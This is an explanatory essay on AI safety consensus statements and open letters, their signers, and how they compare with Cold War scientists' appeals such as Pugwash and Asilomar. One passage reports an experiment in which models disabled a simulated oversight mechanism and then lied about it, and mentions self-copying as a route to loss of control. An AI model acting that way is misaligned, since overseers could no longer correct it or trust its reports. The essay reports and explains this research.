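# Consensus statements on AI safety as a global public good: what they do and who signs them

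## Kinds of statement, and what economists mean by a public good

In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which calls it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang first convened in October 2023. The Venice statement is one of many texts about the dangers of very capable AI systems that scientists, company staff, public figures and governments have signed since 2023.

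The Venice signers' stated reason was that the risks are global. That explains the word "global" but not "public good", a technical term in economics with a fairly strict definition. To judge the sentence, a reader also has to know what the signers meant by safety and how much can be inferred from a signature on such a text. Signatures are easy to misread because people use "statement" for texts produced in quite different ways.

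### Four kinds of text

A consensus statement is a text that a group of invited experts drafts together, usually at a closed meeting, and signs by name. In Venice, scientists spent the first half of a three-day event drafting theirs, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a release from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that then housed the organisers. They then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. A signer need not have helped with the drafting. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, among the Venice signatories, though she joined the scientists only on the second day.

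Someone who signs a consensus statement accepts its wording and lends it their reputation, but commits to little else. Most of the demands in the IDAIS Venice statement are directed at states and AI developers. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, lists the statement as "enacted" on 8 September 2024, but that is a filing category. No legislature voted on the statement, and it has no legal force.

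A few people write an open letter, then ask as many others as they can reach to sign it. The best-known AI example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts, including Bengio and Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page shows 31,810 signatures.

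Before the letter's wide release, some people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed it. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review the names. It labels a signature "verified" only after a further check, such as contacting the signer directly. Even a genuine signature means only agreement with the letter's general thrust, and the institute wrote that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". An open letter is useful for learning how many people share a worry, whereas a consensus statement gives wording that some thirty named people could all accept.

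A scientific assessment, in the sense used here, is a report that an authority commissions to sum up the evidence and set out where experts agree and disagree. Nobody signs it. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for one on general-purpose AI, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The writing team had more than thirty members. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and nominees of over thirty countries and international organisations commented on the draft, and the writing team decided which comments to take up. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. It contains no policy recommendations and notes where experts disagree.

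The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel of its own, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its preliminary report, the subject of ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, is an assessment too. (The ITU, or International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for digital technology.)

Only governments and bodies such as the European Union can endorse an intergovernmental declaration. Officials negotiate the wording, usually before the leaders meet. In the declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), for example, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union "affirm" the importance of cooperation on the science of AI safety and "commend" work already under way. These verbs express an attitude, whereas the "shall" used in treaties creates obligations. A government that endorses a declaration and then does nothing loses some credibility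 but breaks no law. But governments have ministries and budgets, so a declaration can lead to action. The IDAIS signers in Venice credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with the founding of AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that work on testing, research and standards.

A person's name on a document can therefore mean different things. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, advised on the pause letter, signed the Venice statement and chairs the International AI Safety Report. By signing the Venice statement he endorsed its demands, but as chair of the report he is responsible for the quality of a summary that may not match his own opinions.

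### Frontier AI, loss of control and red lines

"AI safety" is a loose term. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses it for measures against accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, including biased decisions and breaches of privacy as well as catastrophes. The Venice signers were concerned with catastrophes, which they said could result from malicious use or loss of human control.

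They were concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. A general-purpose system can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Governments adopted the term in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which Bengio and colleagues quote as saying that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The most capable systems change over time, so a 2023 demand about frontier AI applies to different models in 2026.

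Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They describe a laboratory experiment that suggests how it might begin. Researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. The researchers could end the experiment at any time, but the same behaviour would be loss of control in a system that nobody could switch off, for instance because it had copied itself to computers its operators could not reach. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it implausible, while others think human extinction is a possible outcome.

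A red line is an AI behaviour or use that is off limits whatever its benefits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing six months before the one in Venice, did much to popularise the term among AI scientists. According to the organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signers wanted to prohibit, among other things, systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

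### Rivalry, exclusion and free riding

In ordinary speech, "the public good" means the common interest, and a public service is one that the state provides, but economists mean neither of these by "a public good". The Venice signers seem to have meant the economists' term. The Chinese version in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* uses 全球公共产品 (literally "global public product"), a usual Chinese translation of that term.

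The American economist Paul Samuelson, who gave the idea its modern form in 1954, described goods that one person can consume without reducing what others can consume. Economists now call such goods non-rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with Bruckner's Ninth Symphony, which any number of people can enjoy. In 1959 Richard Musgrave proposed another test, which is whether anyone can keep people from having the good. A landowner can fence off a field, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it, so the streetlight is non-excludable. A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable, whoever supplies it.

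A good can have one property without the other, so there are four combinations. The table gives an everyday and an international example of each. The international examples come from Blomquist and colleagues.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: food; an oil reserve that crosses a border | Club good: a film in a cinema; a satellite network |
| Non-excludable | Common good: fish in an unfenced lake; the resources of Antarctica | Public good: a streetlight; a stable climate |

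A good can move from one category to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio was a public good as long as anyone with a receiver could tune in, and that it stopped being one when digital technology let broadcasters exclude listeners. Excludability depends as much on law as on technology. A fence won't stop a determined trespasser, so land is excludable largely because its owner has the right to have trespassers removed.

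No one can opt out of a public good or choose how much of it to receive. People who would tolerate different amounts of pollution all breathe the same air. If AI safety is a public good, a country willing to accept more risk for faster progress faces the same level of danger as its more cautious neighbours.

A public good is global when it reaches people worldwide. In *What Are Global Public Goods?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, Chin (2021) gives fireworks as an example of a local public good, national defence as a national one and the metric system as a global one. Nobody can stop others from using the metric system, and one person's use doesn't make it less useful to anyone else.

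People who cannot be excluded from a public good have a reason not to pay for it. Each can reason that if the others produce the good, it will be available anyway, and that if they do not, one more contribution will not be enough to produce it. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. If everybody does it, the good is never produced and everybody is worse off than if all had paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces a clear account of this to David Hume. Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if either backs out, but that a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

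Contributing to a public good can mean giving something up, as when people volunteer for military service, or holding back, as when factories limit their pollution. AI safety calls for both, since somebody has to pay for safety research and a developer may have to delay a profitable model because nobody can yet show that it is safe. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and states to do too little of either if each follows its own interest, because a developer bears the whole cost of its precautions while much of the benefit goes to others.

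Within a country, the usual remedy is a government that can tax and regulate. No world government exists to do this for global public goods, and Chin adds that global institutions have to deal with national governments, many of which struggle to supply public goods even at home. Chin's example is the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which rich countries promised money but nobody had the power to make them pay or to keep the United States from withdrawing in 2020.

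### AI as a public good, and its safety as one

The Venice signers made a claim about the safety of AI, whereas others have said that AI itself is a global public good or ought to become one. The claims are easy to confuse, partly because some of the same people make both. In the month of the Venice meeting, Bengio co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, a ten-point text on AI research. Its signers meant to foster AI as a "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) argued that societies can flourish alongside transformative AI only if they manage the technology itself as a global public good.

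AI as it is sold today mostly fails the economists' tests for a public good. Companies charge for their best models and can cut a customer off, so access to a model is closer to a club good, and it is also partly rival when computing power is short. The ideas behind the models are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for the steam engine, where the idea is a public good but any particular engine is rival and excludable. Governments can also restrict access. Blomquist and colleagues point to American moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad, which could divide the world into countries with AI and countries without it.

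"AI should be a global public good" is therefore best read as a demand, either for wider access or for control of the technology in everyone's interest. Bengio's version is mainly about control. In a talk summarised in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), he wanted advanced AI to be "not solely left to market forces or geopolitical rivalry". The Venice signers also wanted governments to act, but their sentence rests on a factual claim, which could turn out to be false, that protection from dangerous AI reaches people in every country, whether or not they helped pay for it.

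The IDAIS signers asked states to cooperate on AI safety and keep it separate from their competition over AI capabilities. In practice, safety and capability can conflict. A developer that lets anyone download a powerful model makes AI less excludable, but it may also make everyone less safe if the model can help somebody build a weapon.

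## Scientists' statements before 2023, from nuclear weapons to the first AI principles

In the 1950s, scientists faced a problem with nuclear weapons much like the one the IDAIS signers described. Rival governments were building a technology that could harm people everywhere and keeping much of what they knew about it secret. In March 1954, Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, produced a far larger explosion than its designers expected. Fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of the crew died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, see the accident as the start of a new wave of concern, in which scientists disputed official assurances that fallout was harmless.

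### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

On 23 December 1954 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, then 82, gave a BBC radio talk about nuclear war called "Man's Peril". More than six million people listened. Russell suggested that neutral countries might appoint a commission to study the effects of such a war, but he soon preferred a declaration by a few eminent scientists, both communist and capitalist. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought the mix of ideologies was critical. He also had to avoid involving pro-Soviet groups such as the World Federation of Scientific Workers, because their support would have discredited the plan in the West. This took some care because the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who worked closely with him on the text, was the federation's acting president.

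Russell wanted Albert Einstein's signature first, because other scientists would then be more willing to sign. On 5 April 1955 he sent Einstein the text and a list of fifteen people he planned to ask. Some days later, on a flight from Rome to Paris, the pilot announced that Einstein had died. Russell thought the plan would fail, but at his hotel he found a short letter in which Einstein agreed to sign. The letter and the fifteen names are in McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*.

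Only five of the fifteen signed. Those who did not included Niels Bohr, Otto Hahn, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn and Li Sze Kuang of China. Russell found four others, bringing the total to eleven with himself and Einstein. Nine of the eleven were Nobel laureates. Leopold Infeld of Poland was the only signer from the Soviet bloc. Although Russell had written the text for both sides, no one from the Soviet Union or China signed it.

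Einstein's death also prevented changes to the wording. Russell recalled in his autobiography that an envoy from Joliot-Curie brought objections to the text the night before the launch. Russell would not alter what Einstein had signed, so they agreed to put the objections in footnotes.

Russell presented the manifesto to the press in London on 9 July 1955. In the closing resolution, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, the signers urged governments to acknowledge publicly that "their purpose cannot be furthered by a world war" and to settle their disputes peacefully. The resolution has no timetable or means of enforcement. Max Born, one of the eleven signers, organised a further appeal, the Mainau Declaration, which 52 Nobel laureates signed, according to History News Network. The signers of the manifesto had also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, which was easier to arrange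 than persuading governments because it needed only a host and funding.

### The Pugwash conferences

Both came from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries met on his estate at Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Seven were American, three Soviet and one Chinese. They came as individuals, not as government representatives, talked in private and published a statement afterwards. The committee they set up to organise further meetings included Skobeltsyn, who had not signed the manifesto. The committee soon broke with Eaton, whom much of the American public had come to see as pro-Soviet. In the 1960s the host countries' science academies paid for the conferences.

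Diplomats would now call Pugwash a Track II dialogue, a meeting where well-connected people from different countries discuss matters of state unofficially. The Soviet participants were only partly unofficial, since their government decided who could go and watched what they did there. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, mentions one who was a KGB agent. But in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other. Joseph Rotblat, the British physicist who ran the organisation until 1973, thought that meeting mattered as much as the subjects discussed.

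### From a breakfast in India to the missile-defence treaty

Pugwash's best-known claim to influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and the treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, so both countries agreed to leave most of their territory undefended.

By the early 1960s, American scientists argued that if one country built a missile shield, its rival could overwhelm it by adding warheads, so both would end up with more weapons. The shield would also make a crisis more dangerous by giving each side a reason to attack first. Suppose a country can intercept 50 warheads and its rival has 1,000. The shield is almost useless against a full attack, but if the country strikes first and destroys 950 of the warheads on the ground, it can intercept the remaining 50.

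Three Americans took this argument to a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. Jack Ruina had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, Carl Kaysen had just left his post as White House deputy national security adviser, and Murray Gell-Mann was a leading particle physicist. As a courtesy, they showed their paper to the Soviet delegation first. Gell-Mann described the response in a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Meeting Millionshchikov*. At breakfast the next morning, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the Americans that their paper was "completely crazy". He said people in Moscow kept asking him what Soviet science could do about American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly when he added that a Soviet government that refused to defend these people would not get a single vote at the next election.

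That summer, Millionshchikov came looking for Gell-Mann in the cafeteria at a physics conference in Dubna, near Moscow. He asked whether Gell-Mann remembered the paper, told him "it's not so crazy", and left. In *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Gell-Mann supposed that Millionshchikov had made the trip only to tell him this. Millionshchikov had met American scientists informally in the months between, and Rani cites two Americans who thought those talks had changed his mind.

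Much of the later persuasion took place in a smaller US-Soviet study group, an offshoot of Pugwash. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side from 1962 to 1975. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) argues that scientists needed small groups like this one to influence policy.

It is harder to document how the argument passed from Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, helped persuade their government. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the leadership took notice of the disagreement. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of Doty's group that December. But Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly,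 though this may be only because Soviet policymaking was so secretive that the records are missing.

Officials were slower to act. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin refused. Gell-Mann, in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, blamed the further delay on the war in South-East Asia and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. His memory for dates was imperfect, since he put the Glassboro summit in 1965, and he told the breakfast story more than thirty years after the event.

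The United States had its own reasons for wanting a treaty, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes them in detail without mentioning Pugwash. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid a costly and unpopular race in missile defences. Under his successor, Richard Nixon, the defence secretary Melvin Laird wanted a system with twelve sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first stage and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest any time soon, so he began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. In April 1970 the American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each side. Officials who shared Laird's view hoped the United States could one day build something better, so they also insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw, as the United States did in 2002.

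Scholars disagree about how much the scientists contributed. Evangelista wrote *Unarmed Forces* to challenge the view, held by many observers, that the physicists and doctors he studied had negligible influence. Kubbig thinks that Pugwash and Doty's group radically changed Moscow's position on missile defence. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista's slides for a 2023 talk, quotes a report that Millionshchikov drafted for his academy in 1972. Millionshchikov, who was assessing his own movement, traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the 1963 test ban. Gardels repeats a similar list in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* when introducing the Venice statement.

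Rani, who takes most of her evidence from Evangelista, finds strong evidence that American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds. Soviet physicists could have read the same argument in American journals, but American scientists wrote there with American interests in mind, while at Pugwash they could explain why limits would serve the Soviet Union too. She finds only weak evidence that this changed Soviet policy. Soviet leaders may have decided by about 1970 that missile defence would never work, in which case they lost nothing by signing a treaty. Or they may still have had hopes for it, in which case the scientists' argument best explains why they gave it up. Rani considers the two about equally likely, but on balance still counts the treaty as a big win for Track II diplomacy. She chose the case because it looked like a success, so it shows what such meetings can achieve at best and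 is little guide to what they usually achieve.

### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists had an easier time in the 1970s because they set out to restrain themselves. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied.

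About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed specially equipped laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American biomedical research, issued similar guidelines. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. The agency relaxed the guidelines as years passed without an accident.

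The people at Asilomar asked for restraint from themselves and colleagues they knew. They mostly gave up time, since the research could resume under safer conditions, and they would have been the first infected by anything that escaped. Their funder could also turn their advice into rules. By contrast, a government in a missile standoff may lose something it thinks it needs to survive if it holds back. It cannot be sure that its rival is holding back too, and no funder can impose rules on it. The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret weapons programme. The guidelines did nothing to stop that programme, which came to use genetic engineering.

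### When governments listen to experts

In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas gave a general account of how experts influence states through "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values and a policy goal, and they agree about what causes what and how to test it. This distinguishes them from lobby groups, which may share a goal but not an understanding of causes, and from ordinary academic disciplines, which often share that understanding but have no common policy goal.

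Haas expected such a network to have most influence when leaders are uncertain, typically because a problem is new and technical or a crisis has discredited the old policy. Leaders may then not know which policy serves their interests, so they turn to people who seem to know. The influence lasts longer if members of the network take posts inside government. Missile defence fits Haas's condition of uncertainty well. Nobody had ever fought a war with nuclear missiles on both sides, so leaders had to rely on theories and models, and scientists supplied many of them.

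Kubbig regards Pugwash and Doty's group as an epistemic community and gives three conditions for their success: they raised an important subject at the right moment, built networks that lasted, and looked for interests that the two sides had in common. Kraft and colleagues are less convinced, because to them Pugwash, with its standing committee and national groups, looks more like an international non-governmental organisation than a loose network of people with the same beliefs. The breakfast in India supports their view, at least for the early years, since one side thought the other's theory was crazy and the group did not yet agree about what causes what.

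A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that governments listen to experts when they already want to act. Johnson wanted to save money, and Laird could not get his system through Congress. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted an arms-control success to improve relations with Washington. Evangelista himself lists other causes of cooperation, including a rough balance of nuclear forces, the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War. The American withdrawal in 2002 also supports the sceptic's view, because the scientific argument against missile defence had changed little in thirty years, but the government in Washington now wanted to build a system.

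But a government that wants an agreement still has to decide what to agree on. In early 1964 one of the most senior physicists in the Soviet Union thought it absurd to limit defences, but in 1970 Soviet negotiators immediately accepted the principle of very low limits. Someone had made the idea acceptable in Moscow in the meantime. It may have been American officials, who were making the same case by then, but the scientists had started earlier and had the trust of their Soviet colleagues. Rani comes close to the sceptic's view, concluding that the scientists succeeded, if they did, because leaders were already inclined towards the policy.

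### The first AI texts

AI researchers began to sign joint texts of their own in 2015. That January, after a closed conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute, which later wrote the pause letter, published an open letter. The signers wanted more research on how to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and an attached paper suggested topics, such as how to verify that a system behaves as intended and how people can keep control of it. They asked nobody to stop doing anything, so the letter was easy to sign. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who later shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all signed it, as did the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and by July it had chosen 37 projects to receive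 about $7 million, when very few funders supported work on AI safety.

That same month, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the institute released a more demanding letter, which called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it, and the number later grew to several thousand. They argued that such weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power built them, others would soon copy them cheaply. They cited the chemists, biologists and physicists who had supported earlier weapons treaties. Governments were already discussing the subject in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and in 2016 they set up a formal group of experts. By 2019 the group had produced eleven guiding principles with no legal force. Several military powers were developing such weapons and opposed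 a ban, the same difficulty Russell had faced in 1955.

In January 2017 the institute brought AI researchers, company leaders, economists and philosophers to Asilomar, deliberately imitating the biologists. The participants discussed a list of draft principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of them supported. Some are about research funding, privacy or sharing the benefits of AI. Others anticipate later demands, such as that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that systems able to improve or copy themselves should be under strict control. The institute then opened the list to signatures, and well over a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed, along with Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

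A 90 percent threshold favours wording that nearly everyone can accept, and most of the principles do not specify who should do what. The California legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution that created no obligations. In 1976 a single agency was able to write the biologists' recommendations into the terms of its grants, but in 2017 competing companies paid for much of the leading AI research, and they could sign the principles and interpret them as they liked.

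The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 came from organisations rather than individuals. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute supported by the science ministry and the city government, issued them with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The fifteen principles cover research, use and governance. They call on developers to control risks and on countries to avoid a "malicious AI race", and they encourage research on the dangers of human-level and superhuman AI. A month later, an expert committee under the science ministry published eight national governance principles that overlapped considerably with the Beijing ones. Because the ministry was behind both texts, it is hard to tell whether the researchers had persuaded officials or had written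 down what officials already thought.

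## Two statements of 2023: the pause letter and the sentence on extinction

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cites one of the Asilomar principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. The institute complained that this was not happening and asked AI developers to stop their most ambitious work for six months, but none did. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It contained no request that a company could carry out or refuse, and the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission quoted it in speeches.

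### The pause letter

The institute wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month, and its competitors were hurrying to catch up. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

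The letter does not define "more powerful". In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. Only a handful of companies could afford such runs. Other research and the sale of existing products could continue. The letter also listed requests for governments, including new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute admitted that these would take more than six months.

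OpenAI had written that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems, and might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The pause letter quoted this statement, agreed with it, and added that "that point is now."

When the letter became public at the end of March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Pranksters had added the names of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Meta's Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute removed these names and tightened its checks, but Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*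 found Altman's name back on the list soon afterwards, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. The institute then stopped displaying new names until it had checked them.

Published counts of the pause letter's signatures vary widely. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave 1,800 on 31 March. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the number at over 50,000 less than two months after the letter's date, yet the Future of Life Institute's page still shows fewer than 32,000. The higher figure may include signatures that the institute had not checked or later removed.

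Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping. This is the free-rider problem again, since a company that paused alone would have lost customers and staff to its rivals. The institute had hoped that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure, but nobody had the power to make the companies agree to one.

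Tegmark also told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

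They signed mostly for the letter's effect on other people. Some hoped to get the attention of regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". The sample is small, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. But cases like Vardi's show that some people signed a long letter while agreeing with little of it.

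### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, gave signers far less to disagree with. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times why the statement was only one sentence long (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about particular risks or what to do about them. A list of 30 possible interventions, he said, "dilutes the message".

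More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, and Time later reported more than 500. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft signed, but the leaders of Meta did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, as did several professors at Chinese institutions, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, who helped convene the first IDAIS meeting that October. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and seems to have avoided the trouble with impostors.

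Altman had not signed the pause letter. He had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) pointed out that the 22-word sentence on extinction hardly has more nuance. But that sentence doesn't call for a pause, so it doesn't need such detail, and Altman could sign it without changing anything OpenAI was doing.

### How a list creates common knowledge

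According to the introduction to the sentence, the centre wanted both to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. People who each know a fact separately may not dare to speak about it until they know that others know it too.

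Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 60 of them privately worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each of the 60 believes that only 10 colleagues share the worry, and would voice it publicly only if at least 30 others did too. So all 60 stay silent, which makes the worry look rare and gives nobody reason to revise the estimate of 10.

Now suppose a pollster discovers the true number and tells each of the 60 in private. They still say nothing. Anna, one of the 60, knows that 59 colleagues share her worry. But as far as she can tell, they still think they are in a tiny minority, so she expects them to keep quiet and leave her to speak alone. The others reason the same way about her.

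Finally, suppose an organiser publishes a list of all 60 names. Anna can see the names and knows that everyone else on the list can see them too. She now expects 59 people to stand with her, well above the 30 she needs. Each of the others expects the same, so they can all start talking.

The organiser still has to collect the names before anyone feels safe. This is possible because people differ in how many other names they need to see before they sign. If 5 of the 60 would sign alone, another 15 would sign once they saw 5 names, and the remaining 40 would sign once they saw 20, the list grows from 5 to 20 to 60. Without the first 5, nobody else would sign. Bertrand Russell wanted Einstein's signature first for much the same reason. The Center for AI Safety began with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. The text then reached the large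 AI companies, where some employees signed.

Hendrycks described the situation before the extinction statement much as in the example. Roose quotes him as saying that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many privately expressed concern. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Tegmark gave a similar reason for the pause letter, saying that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming like "Luddite scaremongers".

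The sentence on extinction was better suited to this purpose. Someone who saw Vardi's name on the pause letter would probably have concluded, wrongly, that he agreed with most of it. A signature on the sentence is harder to misread because the sentence makes only one claim. But a list of signatories includes only the people who said yes. Sixty names could be most of a field of 100 or a tiny fraction of a field of 10,000, so it takes a survey to find out how widely a field agrees.

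It is hard to tell how much the two texts changed what people were willing to say. Warnings about AI do reach more people now. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a warning posted by Jacob Coxon had drawn more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune thought the argument had changed less than the audience. But AI systems had also become far more capable by then, which alone could explain much of the interest.

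### Agreement on a priority and none on a remedy

The Columbia Journalism Review observed that the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. They could also disagree about its size, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can both call reducing it a global priority. The statement's comparisons do not settle the remedy either, because governments deal with pandemics through vaccines and disease surveillance and with nuclear war largely through deterrence and treaties.

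Two of the best-known signatories of the sentence on extinction soon recommended incompatible policies. Altman wanted the government to license the makers of the most capable models. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published that September, Bengio (2023) warned that licensing could leave dangerous power with the few companies that held a licence. He wanted a network of independent nonprofit laboratories, funded mainly by governments, to work on defences against AI systems that escape control.

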